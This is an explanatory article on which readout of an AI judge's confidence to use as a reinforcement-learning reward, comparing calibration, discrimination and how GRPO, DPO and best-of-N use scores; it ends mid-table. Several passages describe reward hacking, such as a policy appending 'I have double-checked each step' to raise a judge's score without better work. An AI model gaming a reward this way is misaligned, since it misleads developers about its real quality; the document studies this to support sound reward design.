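# Which readout of an AI evaluator's belief should become the training reward

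## What is an evaluator's belief, and how can it be read?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For arithmetic or computer code, a short program can often check the answer and assign the reward. Essays, proofs and advice are harder to check that way, so developers often have a second language model judge the answers and assign the rewards.

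The policy is the model being trained, and the evaluator, or judge, is the model that grades it. A readout is any procedure that turns the evaluator's judgment into a number. Four readouts are common, and they can give four different numbers for the same judgment. The choice of readout matters because training changes the policy in whatever way raises the number it receives.

### How an evaluator supplies the reward

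NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for its NeMo Gym training toolkit, shows one full turn of the loop. The goal is to stop a policy from refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. After the policy answers a request, the toolkit pastes the request and the answer into a template and sends it to the judge. The judge writes a short analysis and ends with the label "complied" or "refused". A parser converts "complied" to a reward of 1.0 and "refused" to 0.0, or assigns 0.5 if neither label appears. The training algorithm then uses the reward to update the policy.

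That reward is coarse because the policy gets 1.0 whether the judge's output was almost evenly split or close to certain. The finer readouts are meant to capture this difference.

An evaluator can be a trained reward model, a prompted judge or a debate judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers train a reward model to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that RLHF relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. A prompted judge, like the one in NVIDIA's tutorial, is a general-purpose model given written grading instructions rather than trained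 to predict people's choices. A debate judge reads arguments from models on opposing sides before it gives a verdict.

Any of these readouts can score one answer alone or compare two, and the numbers mean different things. A comparison gives the probability that answer A is better than answer B, so a maths solution with a single slip might get 0.95 against a page of nonsense and still be wrong. The order of the answers can also affect a comparison, since a judge may favour whichever answer is in a particular position. Some of NVIDIA's judge servers make a second call with the answers swapped to catch this.

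### One judgment, four numbers

Suppose a policy has written a solution to a maths problem, and a judge must decide whether the solution is correct. (The numbers here are invented.)

The simplest readout is verbalized confidence, a probability or score that the evaluator writes as text. If the evaluator writes "yes, 85% confident", the reward is 0.85. If it writes "no, 85% confident", the reward is 0.15, because 85% confidence in "no" leaves a 15% probability of "yes". The wording of the request is also a design choice. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compares prompts that ask for a number from 0 to 1 with prompts that ask for one from 0 to 100. It also compares asking "how confident you are" with asking how likely the answer is to be correct.

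The answer-token probability comes from the probabilities that a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary before it emits one. Suppose the judge assigns 0.873 to "yes", 0.027 to "no" and the remaining 0.10 to all other tokens. Normalizing over the two allowed verdicts gives "yes" a probability of 0.873 / (0.873 + 0.027) = 0.97.

To measure vote frequency, the developer runs the judge several times on the same solution, with some randomness in the sampling, and calculates the fraction of runs that end in "yes". If six of eight runs end in "yes", the readout is 0.75.

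The fourth number requires an extra part called a reward-model head. This small trained layer maps the language model's hidden state, its internal numerical representation of the text, to a single score. Liu and colleagues write the score as r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is the hidden state for prompt x and answer y, and η is a list of learned weights. In this example, the head gives a score of 2.1. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−r), converts any score to a value between 0 and 1, and turns 2.1 into 0.89.

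The candidates for the reward are 0.85, 0.97, 0.75 and 0.89. Only the 0.85 is explicitly a probability that the solution is correct, though all four look like one. The judge's 85 was sampled, so another run might have produced 80 or 90. The 0.97 is the probability that the next token is "yes", given all the text before it. The 0.75 estimates the probability that a fresh run of the judge will end in "yes". It is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15, because it comes from only eight runs.

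What the 0.89 means depends on how developers trained the head. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes heads that learn from answers labelled correct or incorrect. The logistic function turns their scores into predicted probabilities of correctness. Heads that learn from preference pairs are more common, and only the differences between their scores are meaningful. Adding 1 to every score would leave every comparison unchanged but move this solution from 0.89 to 0.96. For these heads, 0.89 is the predicted probability that this solution would beat an imaginary one with a score of zero.

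Two numbers can both be correct and still disagree if they measure different things. Suppose the judge that produced the 0.97 and the 0.75 reasons in writing before each verdict, and is run eight times. In six runs, the reasoning approves the solution, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.97. In the other two, the reasoning identifies a suspicious step, and "yes" has a probability of 0.09. The average over all eight runs is 0.75. A developer who reads the token probability at the end of one approving run gets 0.97, which is correct for that run but leaves out the chance that the reasoning would have identified a suspicious step.

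The probability a model states can depend heavily on which reasoning it happens to sample. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case came from differences in the sampled reasoning.

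The readout also depends on temperature, a setting that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. Low values sharpen the distribution and high values flatten it, so a "yes" at 0.97 with temperature 1 becomes 0.85 at temperature 2 and 0.999 at temperature 0.5. If the judge answers in one token with no reasoning, vote frequency converges on the token probability at the chosen temperature, and near temperature zero all eight votes agree. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that any confidence a model has should depend on the model, whereas the user chooses the temperature. They suggest the value used in training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary choice.

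### Good rankings, bad probabilities

An evaluator is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 70% of the solutions it gives a 70% chance of being correct should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to score correct answers above wrong ones, whatever the scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. To measure calibration, researchers often sort cases into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

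A judge can rank solutions well without being calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to each of five correct solutions and 0.85 to each of five wrong ones. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0, but its scores are poor probabilities, since none of the solutions at 0.85 is correct. The squared error is 0.0025 for each correct solution and 0.7225 for each wrong one, so the Brier score, which is the mean squared error, is 0.3625. A second judge gives 0.5 to everything. It is perfectly calibrated on this set and gets a better (lower) Brier score of 0.25, but it cannot distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. A developer with a few labelled examples could repair the first judge by replacing 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0, but no rescaling would help the second judge separate the solutions, because it gives them all the same score.

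Real measurements show the same split. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets. They kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.568 when the prompt was just the question, and 0.757 when it was the prompt the model had originally answered. The average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because scores that had mostly been far too low became too high, and ECE counts both errors alike. The models were rating their own answers, so the figures may not carry over to a judge grading another model. But the result does show that a report of an answer's token probability is incomplete without the prompt.

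Calibration and discrimination describe an evaluator on a fixed set of answers, but training keeps changing the answers. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without really improving. This is called reward hacking, where the reward rises but what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. The standard precaution is to penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

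Exploitability is how easily optimization can raise a readout without raising true quality. Suppose the policy starts ending every solution with "I have double-checked each step", but its solutions are correct no more often than before. If the head score rises from 2.1 to 3.0 while the vote stays at six of eight, the head is more exploitable by that trick. Another trick might raise the vote but not the head score. Good calibration before training doesn't show that a readout is hard to exploit, because the test answers came from a policy that had not yet learned the trick.

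### In what sense an evaluator has a belief

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's probabilities concern the next token, which is different from strength of belief in a proposition. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models do have them, asking the model, sampling it repeatedly and reading its token probabilities may all fail to track those degrees of belief.

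Reward design can get by with a more modest notion. Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that predicts how a model will respond to many different questions about the same case. For a yes-or-no question j, they assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The constants α_j and β_j belong to the question, and z belongs to the case. Because β_j is positive, a higher z must make "yes" more likely on every question. If a single z per case predicts the answers well, talk of a belief is useful, whatever is going on inside the model. If the answers to different questions do not hang together, no z will fit.

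The experiments covered three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case, some with a probability and others with a decision or a bet. For highly capable models, z inferred from one group of responses ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

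This is decent evidence that a strong evaluator has something stable to read out. But none of the three tasks had a model grading another model's work, and the test measures whether a model's responses agree with one another, so a consistently mistaken model could pass.

### Wrong belief or wrong readout

With belief in this modest sense, a bad reward can have two separate causes. The first is that the evaluator may be wrong. If the maths solution has a sign error in its fourth line and the judge doesn't detect it under any prompt, the stated confidence, token probability, votes and head score will probably all be high, so switching between them won't help. Fixing this takes a better evaluator or more help for the current one.

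Alternatively, the evaluator's processing separates good solutions from bad ones, but the readout loses the distinction. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes this in small models (3 to 9 billion parameters). When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models give near-maximum values more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The spread of their token probabilities on the same questions separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

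Token probabilities can fail in the same way. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as a judge that wrote its verdicts in a structured data format. On three public benchmarks, 99% or more of the answer-token probabilities were above 0.999, and using them to separate right verdicts from wrong ones worked about as well as chance or worse, with AUROCs from 0.37 to 0.52. A score computed from features of the judge's written analysis, such as whether the individual steps supported the final verdict, reached 0.72 to 0.91. The comparison is a little uneven because only the second score came from a small statistical model fitted to labelled examples. Still, the analysis plainly contained information that the verdict token's probability did not reflect.

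Neither stated confidence nor token probability is consistently the more overconfident readout. On ten-option exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above the average token probability, and even further above the models' accuracy. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which covers 490 pairs of answers, token probabilities were the overconfident readout. In the bin where they averaged 0.98 in favour of answer A, A was the better answer 61% of the time. Across all bins, stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average and token probabilities by 0.27. Models answered questions in the first study and judged pairs in the second, but comparing the studies cannot establish whether that or some other difference caused the reversal.

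A mistaken belief is hard to tell apart from a faulty readout because nobody observes the belief directly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about repeated sampling. If the answer frequencies for logically related questions contradict each other, the model's degrees of belief may be incoherent, or the frequencies may not reflect those degrees of belief. A practical check is to apply a second readout to the same evaluator and the same cases. If the second readout separates good answers from bad and the first does not, the first readout is at fault. If every readout fails, the evaluator is the more likely cause, though an untried readout might still succeed. Calibration error alone cannot distinguish the two faults, since either can produce it.

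### Access and cost

Developers who hold a model's weights can use any of the four readouts. Those who rent a model over the internet have fewer options.

| Readout | Value in the example | Model calls per answer | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.85 | 1 | Text output |
| Answer-token probability | 0.97 | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Vote frequency | 0.75 | 8 | Text output, with random sampling |
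| Reward-model head | 0.89 | 1, with no text to generate | Model weights and labelled training data |

Voting takes the most compute. Grading 100,000 answers in a training run with eight votes each requires 800,000 verdicts, or twice that if every verdict is a comparison run in both orders. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's guide to calling its Claude models through OpenAI's software, states that each request can return only one response, so every vote there needs a separate request. The head takes little compute per answer, but someone has to collect the labels and train it first.

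Token probabilities are the item most often missing. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed the main closed models and reported that Claude has never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can now request token probabilities only with the model's reasoning switched off, which isn't possible for the two strongest models in the guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The other models in the family allow it, but a judge may reach different verdicts without reasoning, so switching it off changes the evaluator as well as the readout.

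## What does a training algorithm need from the reward?

Suppose a judge assigns a 95% probability to answers that have a 70% chance of being correct, and distorts all other probabilities along the same rising curve, so better answers still score higher. A training algorithm that uses only the ranking of the scores would select the same answers as it would with a calibrated judge. An algorithm that also uses the size of the scores can push the policy about three and a half times as far as it should.

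### Best-of-N needs only the order

Best-of-N samples N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use it to choose an answer for a user or to collect good answers for further finetuning. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 become log-odds of 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94, and the third answer wins on both scales. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that an evaluator that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, however poor its scores are as probabilities.

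The top of the ranking matters most. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected quality of the chosen answer as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du,

where u is an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and Q(u) is the average true quality at that position. With N = 64, about half of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores, so a reward model that ranks well on average can still fail where it counts. In simulations where the errors did not depend on quality, bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors never made a larger N harmful. Heavy-tailed errors, which occasionally give a bad answer an enormous score, eventually pulled quality back towards that of a random answer. On real answers from several domains, failures at the top were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation.

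Rounding can break the invariance. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored its reward scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and on average only 6 to 40% of the scores for a prompt were distinct. Such ties can only lower the expected rank of the chosen answer. Token probabilities near 1 are especially likely to tie, because bfloat16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to 1, but their log-odds, 6.9 and 9.2, stay distinct if the developer computes them before rounding.

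### Policy gradients also need the gaps

Policy-gradient algorithms make an answer more likely if it scores above some baseline and less likely if it scores below. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the baseline comes from other answers to the same prompt. The algorithm samples G answers, scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε),

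where r_i is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the push on that answer.

Adding a constant b to every reward raises the mean by b, so b cancels. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant a multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by a, so a cancels too (apart from ε). *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a proof. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 therefore train the policy the same way as 20, 40, 60 and 80. A nonlinear change to the scale affects training because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. The table shows the advantages for one group of four answers on three scales.

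| Judge's probability | Advantage with probability as reward | With log-probability | With log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.20 | −1.26 | −0.98 |
| 0.59 | −0.76 | −0.68 | −0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.54 |

The answers rank in the same order in every column, but log-odds give most of the positive advantage to the top answer. If the judge had given that answer 0.999 instead of 0.99, the 0.90 answer's advantage would be −0.06 with log-odds, so training would slightly discourage the second-best answer. With plain probability, that answer's advantage would still be 0.74.

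Bending has no effect in two cases. If the reward is always 0 or 1, it has only one gap, so any increasing transformation just shifts and rescales it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out the other case: with only two answers per prompt, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. GRPO on pairs therefore uses no more information than best-of-N does.

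Some algorithms subtract a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean reward of the other answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the resulting advantages differ only by a constant factor. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the update unchanged, but doubling the rewards now doubles it.

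### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

A developer could use a judge's probability p, log p or log(p / (1 − p)) as the reward. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 both add 0.09 to p, but the first adds more to log p and the second adds more to log(p / (1 − p)).

The effect is easiest to see in RLHF with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(u/γ) and renormalizes, where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. Raising an answer's reward by Δu therefore multiplies its probability relative to another answer's by exp(Δu/γ). The last two columns below use γ = 1.

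| Reward | Gain, 0.50 to 0.59 | Gain, 0.90 to 0.99 | Factor, 0.50 to 0.59 | Factor, 0.90 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Log-probability | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds | 0.36 | 2.40 | 1.44 | 11 |

A log-odds reward rises steeply near certainty. Going from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 2.20 to the reward, and going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds even more. Wang and colleagues extend the example to an increase from 0.99 to 0.999, which multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 10 with log-odds but only about 1.01 with log-probability. Yet a learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such answers.

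Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identify a related problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one answer wins every comparison in the data, its log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy never produces the other answer, however strong the penalty. This is likely in small samples. If a judge approves an answer in 80% of runs, eight votes will all be favourable about 17% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prefer plain probability because it is bounded, so the penalty keeps working.

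A log-probability reward gives more credit for improving a bad answer than for improving a good one by the same amount. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.30 to the reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.10. Log-probability also suits rewards that combine several requirements, because adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that scores 0.90 on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that scores 0.45 and 0.99. The two answers have equal summed log-odds, but the balanced answer has the higher summed log-probability. If the two judgments are independent, it is also 1.8 times as likely to meet both requirements. The weakness of log-probability is that a probability of zero gives a reward of minus infinity.

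When the reward is the judge's plain probability that an answer is correct, each percentage point adds the same amount of reward. If the judge is calibrated, the average reward equals the expected share of correct answers, which is often what the developer wants to maximize.

The scales can also favour different strategies. Suppose one way of writing proofs always gets a probability of 0.70, while a riskier way gets 0.99 half the time and 0.40 otherwise. The average probabilities are 0.70 and 0.695, which slightly favours the steady strategy, and log-probability favours it more strongly. The average log-odds are 0.85 and 2.10, which strongly favours the riskier strategy.

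### Soft labels use the probability itself

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. It takes the ratio of answer A's probability to answer B's under the policy and divides it by the same ratio under the reference model. Multiplying the logarithm of the result by a constant β gives a number h, and the logistic function turns h into the policy's implied preference ρ for A. When a hard label marks A as the better answer, DPO keeps pushing ρ towards 1.

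Conservative DPO replaces the hard label with a soft label p̂, such as a judge's probability that A is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) shows that the gradient of conservative DPO is proportional to p̂ − ρ, where ρ is the policy's implied preference. The gradient reaches zero when ρ equals p̂, so the judge's probability becomes the target. If p̂ should be 0.70, the target in log-odds is h = 0.85. If an overconfident judge gives 0.95 instead, the target is h = 2.94, about three and a half times as far from the reference model, even though the judge ranked the pair correctly.

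The paper's method, geometric DPO, uses the label mainly as a weight. Its gradient includes the factor 2p̂ − 1, which is 0.90 for a label of 0.95 and 0.10 for a label of 0.55, so nearly tied pairs have little influence. A miscalibrated judge still gives some pairs too much weight, but it no longer sets the stopping point directly.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good policy. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO fitted the preference data accurately, but its most likely action had a low reward because the training data had a peak at that action. With labels from Google's PaLM 2-L model, geometric DPO improved most on conservative DPO where most labels were moderately confident.

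| Algorithm | Changes to the scores that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| GRPO, two answers per prompt | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| GRPO, larger groups | Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one |
| RLOO and Dr. GRPO | Adding a constant |
| Conservative DPO with soft labels | None |

### When calibration matters

Miscalibration doesn't change the ranking of answers to one prompt if the same increasing curve distorts all their scores. But if a judge is more overconfident about long answers than short ones, a long answer with a true probability of 0.60 can score higher than a short one with a true probability of 0.70.

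Averaging can produce a wrong ranking even when the judge's distortion preserves the order of the individual probabilities. In debate training, an opening argument can lead to many continuations, and its reward may be the average of the judge's probabilities at the ends of those branches. Suppose opening A leads to two equally likely branches with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, and opening B leads to 0.72 in both. A is better, with an average of 0.75 against 0.72. Now suppose the judge is overconfident and doubles every log-odds. It reports 0.997 and 0.60 for A's branches and 0.87 for both of B's. The averages are now 0.80 for A and 0.87 for B, so B gets the higher reward even though the judge ranked the individual branches correctly.

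Only adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant is certain to preserve the order of averages. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of judges, to repeated runs of one judge, and even without an explicit averaging step, because reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward. If A and B are policy behaviors that lead to these scores, training will reinforce the wrong one.

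Rubrics, which score an answer on several criteria, also require those criteria to share a scale. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, and answer B scores 0.4 and 0.7. A wins by 1.3 to 1.1. If the clarity scores were three times as large, B would win by 2.5 to 2.3. *MO-GRPO* addresses this by normalizing each reward within the group before adding them up. This removes differences in scale between criteria, but it does not correct a nonlinear scale, where equal differences in score represent unequal differences in quality.

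Comparisons across prompts also need a common scale. Suppose a developer finetunes on every answer that scores above 0.8, and the judge is lenient about essays and strict about proofs. Essays will be overrepresented in the training set, even if the judge ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly. Heads trained on preference pairs are even worse for this because, as Wang and colleagues note, the arbitrary constant in their scores can differ from prompt to prompt.

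GRPO avoids much of this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so if the judge scores essays from 0.1 to 0.9 but proofs only from 0.45 to 0.55, the policy learns mostly from essays. GRPO would give both the same spread, but the division also changes the training objective. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the policy's success rate s on each prompt, while GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin(√s). Under GRPO, a small improvement on a prompt with a 1% or 99% success rate therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

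### Ties and near-ties

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many such groups, because a policy often gets an easy prompt right every time or a hard one wrong every time. Finer readouts can give the answers in these groups different rewards.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested this with GRPO. The judge gave either a True/False verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, and the study held the rest of the protocol and the training settings fixed. Ratings reduced ties between answers in all eight settings and fully tied groups in seven. They improved the trained policies' test scores less consistently, coming out ahead in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, ratings would come out ahead in at least 10 about 23% of the time. When the judge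 was the open model GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were ahead in seven of eight comparisons, so extra levels may help mainly when the judge can use them well. The study mostly isolates the effect of granularity, though asking for a rating may also change how the judge assesses an answer.

A readout with many possible values doesn't help if it always gives nearly the same one. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score with a check on whether a plan worked when executed. It proves that a constant judge score adds nothing to the ranking inside a GRPO group. The token probabilities that Qi and colleagues measured would be close to constant as a judge score, since nearly all were above 0.999.

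Near-ties can be worse than exact ties because GRPO magnifies the small differences between scores. Scores of 0.970, 0.971, 0.972 and 0.973 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the differences in the third decimal place are noise, the policy gets a full-size update in a random direction. According to *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), judge noise corrupts the advantages when it is large relative to the true differences within the group.

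*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommender systems, where the reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If only one of eight lists contains a named item, that list's advantage is about 2.65 whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. This is because the advantage calculation divides by the group's standard deviation. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the effect of the division varies little. With fractional rewards, the division can magnify one person's vote 40 times. One training run on a 3-billion-parameter model diverged after about 850 steps. A run on a different model, with answer length controlled, was stable, so the paper treats the 40-fold figure as a worst case. Vote frequency is also a fractional reward, so the same arithmetic applies.

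A term that is small in the total reward can dominate the advantage in the same way, as *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows. If every answer fails the main test, the rewards differ only by a small bonus for something else, and the division cancels the bonus's weight.

The answers in a group share a mean and a standard deviation, so one noisy score changes the advantages of all of them. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same grader score fixed groups of answers twice. The advantages in a group shifted together, and the two sets of scores sometimes produced updates in opposing directions. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which keeps near-ties from producing large updates. But in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, dividing by it helped a 2-billion-parameter model.

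### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues study what happens when rewards are close together but correctly ordered. They define reward variance as the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt. In their first theorem, they prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. When the policy's likely answers all get similar rewards, changing their probabilities barely changes the expected reward, so the gradient is small. They also show that the gradient can't grow quickly.

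The second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if the model gives almost equal rewards to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Training is fast with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher reward than any other answer. A third theorem shows that which reward model is better depends on the policy, since a model that separates one policy's typical answers may give another policy's answers nearly equal rewards.

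The main experiment used RLOO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a strong reward model called ArmoRM standing in for true human preferences. Five trained reward models misranked 34 to 41% of pairs of Pythia's own answers. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores, squeezed together without changing their order. Its accuracy was therefore perfect, but its variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. Pythia improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models.

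Best-of-N would pick the same answers with ArmoRM's original scores as with the squeezed ones, but the squeezing cut the reward variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Two readouts that rank answers identically can therefore differ as training rewards.

Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts). Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, and a combination of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. There were only a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. High variance wasn't enough to produce the best policies in a second experiment, which used public reward models. Training on the model with the highest variance raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate.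 Long training on an imperfect reward can also end in reward hacking.

The theory assumes exact gradients, and the second and third theorems use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The language models trained had at most 3 billion parameters. Multiplying the rewards by a constant also doesn't solve the problem of low reward variance, because it magnifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal, and it did not change the trends in preliminary tests. GRPO's division rescales each group's rewards in a similar way, so a low-variance readout may give GRPO noisy updates and RLOO small ones.

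### Random errors in the verdict

Some evaluator errors act like a shift and a rescaling. Suppose a judge gives rewards of 0 or 1, wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, at random. A bad answer's expected reward is 0.10 and a good one's is 0.80, instead of 0 and 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the general formula:

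expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*,

where r* is the correct reward, ρ⁺ is the rate of wrong acceptances and ρ⁻ the rate of wrong rejections. The baseline removes the first term. The signal shrinks by the factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is 0.7 in this example. Learning should be slower but in the right direction as long as J is positive.

Several experiments fit this prediction. Gupta and Joshi report one in which training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 75.9% on a maths benchmark. With the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, it still reached 72.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write code and found that the type of error mattered too. At J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared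 with 20.8% when there were no errors.

Flipping some of the rewards within a group seems to do more damage than flipping all of them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the noise-free run, whereas flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Ties are a plausible explanation. If all eight answers in a group are correct, flipping every reward leaves them tied and the policy unchanged, but flipping only one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65.

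The same verifier can also affect training and best-of-N differently. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) argues that training averages noisy rewards over a group, while best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate, and candidates are closest together at the top of the ranking.

Errors that depend on the content of an answer don't fit the formula, because no single shift and rescaling describes them. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the model's own mistakes as the reference answers, so the reward favoured errors the model already tended to make. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Two training refinements, adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling, did no better than ordinary GRPO.

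## How well do answer-token probabilities work as a reward?

Answer-token probabilities usually grade answers better than the single verdict a judge writes, mainly because they separate answers that would otherwise tie. There is less evidence that they train better policies. In the most direct comparison, they helped on exam questions from many subjects under two reinforcement-learning algorithms but not under a third, and they made almost no difference on maths.

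### From logits to a reward

A language model's token probabilities come from raw scores called logits. To turn logits into a reward, a developer chooses the verdict tokens, such as "yes" and "no", and ends the prompt where the verdict belongs. The judge processes the whole text once, and the developer reads the logits of the verdict tokens at the next position. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

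P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_k is the logit of verdict token k and the sum covers only the verdict tokens. With logits of 5.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", P(yes) is 1 / (1 + e^−3.5) = 0.97, and this is the reward.

If the verdict is a rating, the verdict tokens are numbers and the usual reward is the expected score, Σ k · P(k). The table shows invented probabilities for two answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

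| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| P(3) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
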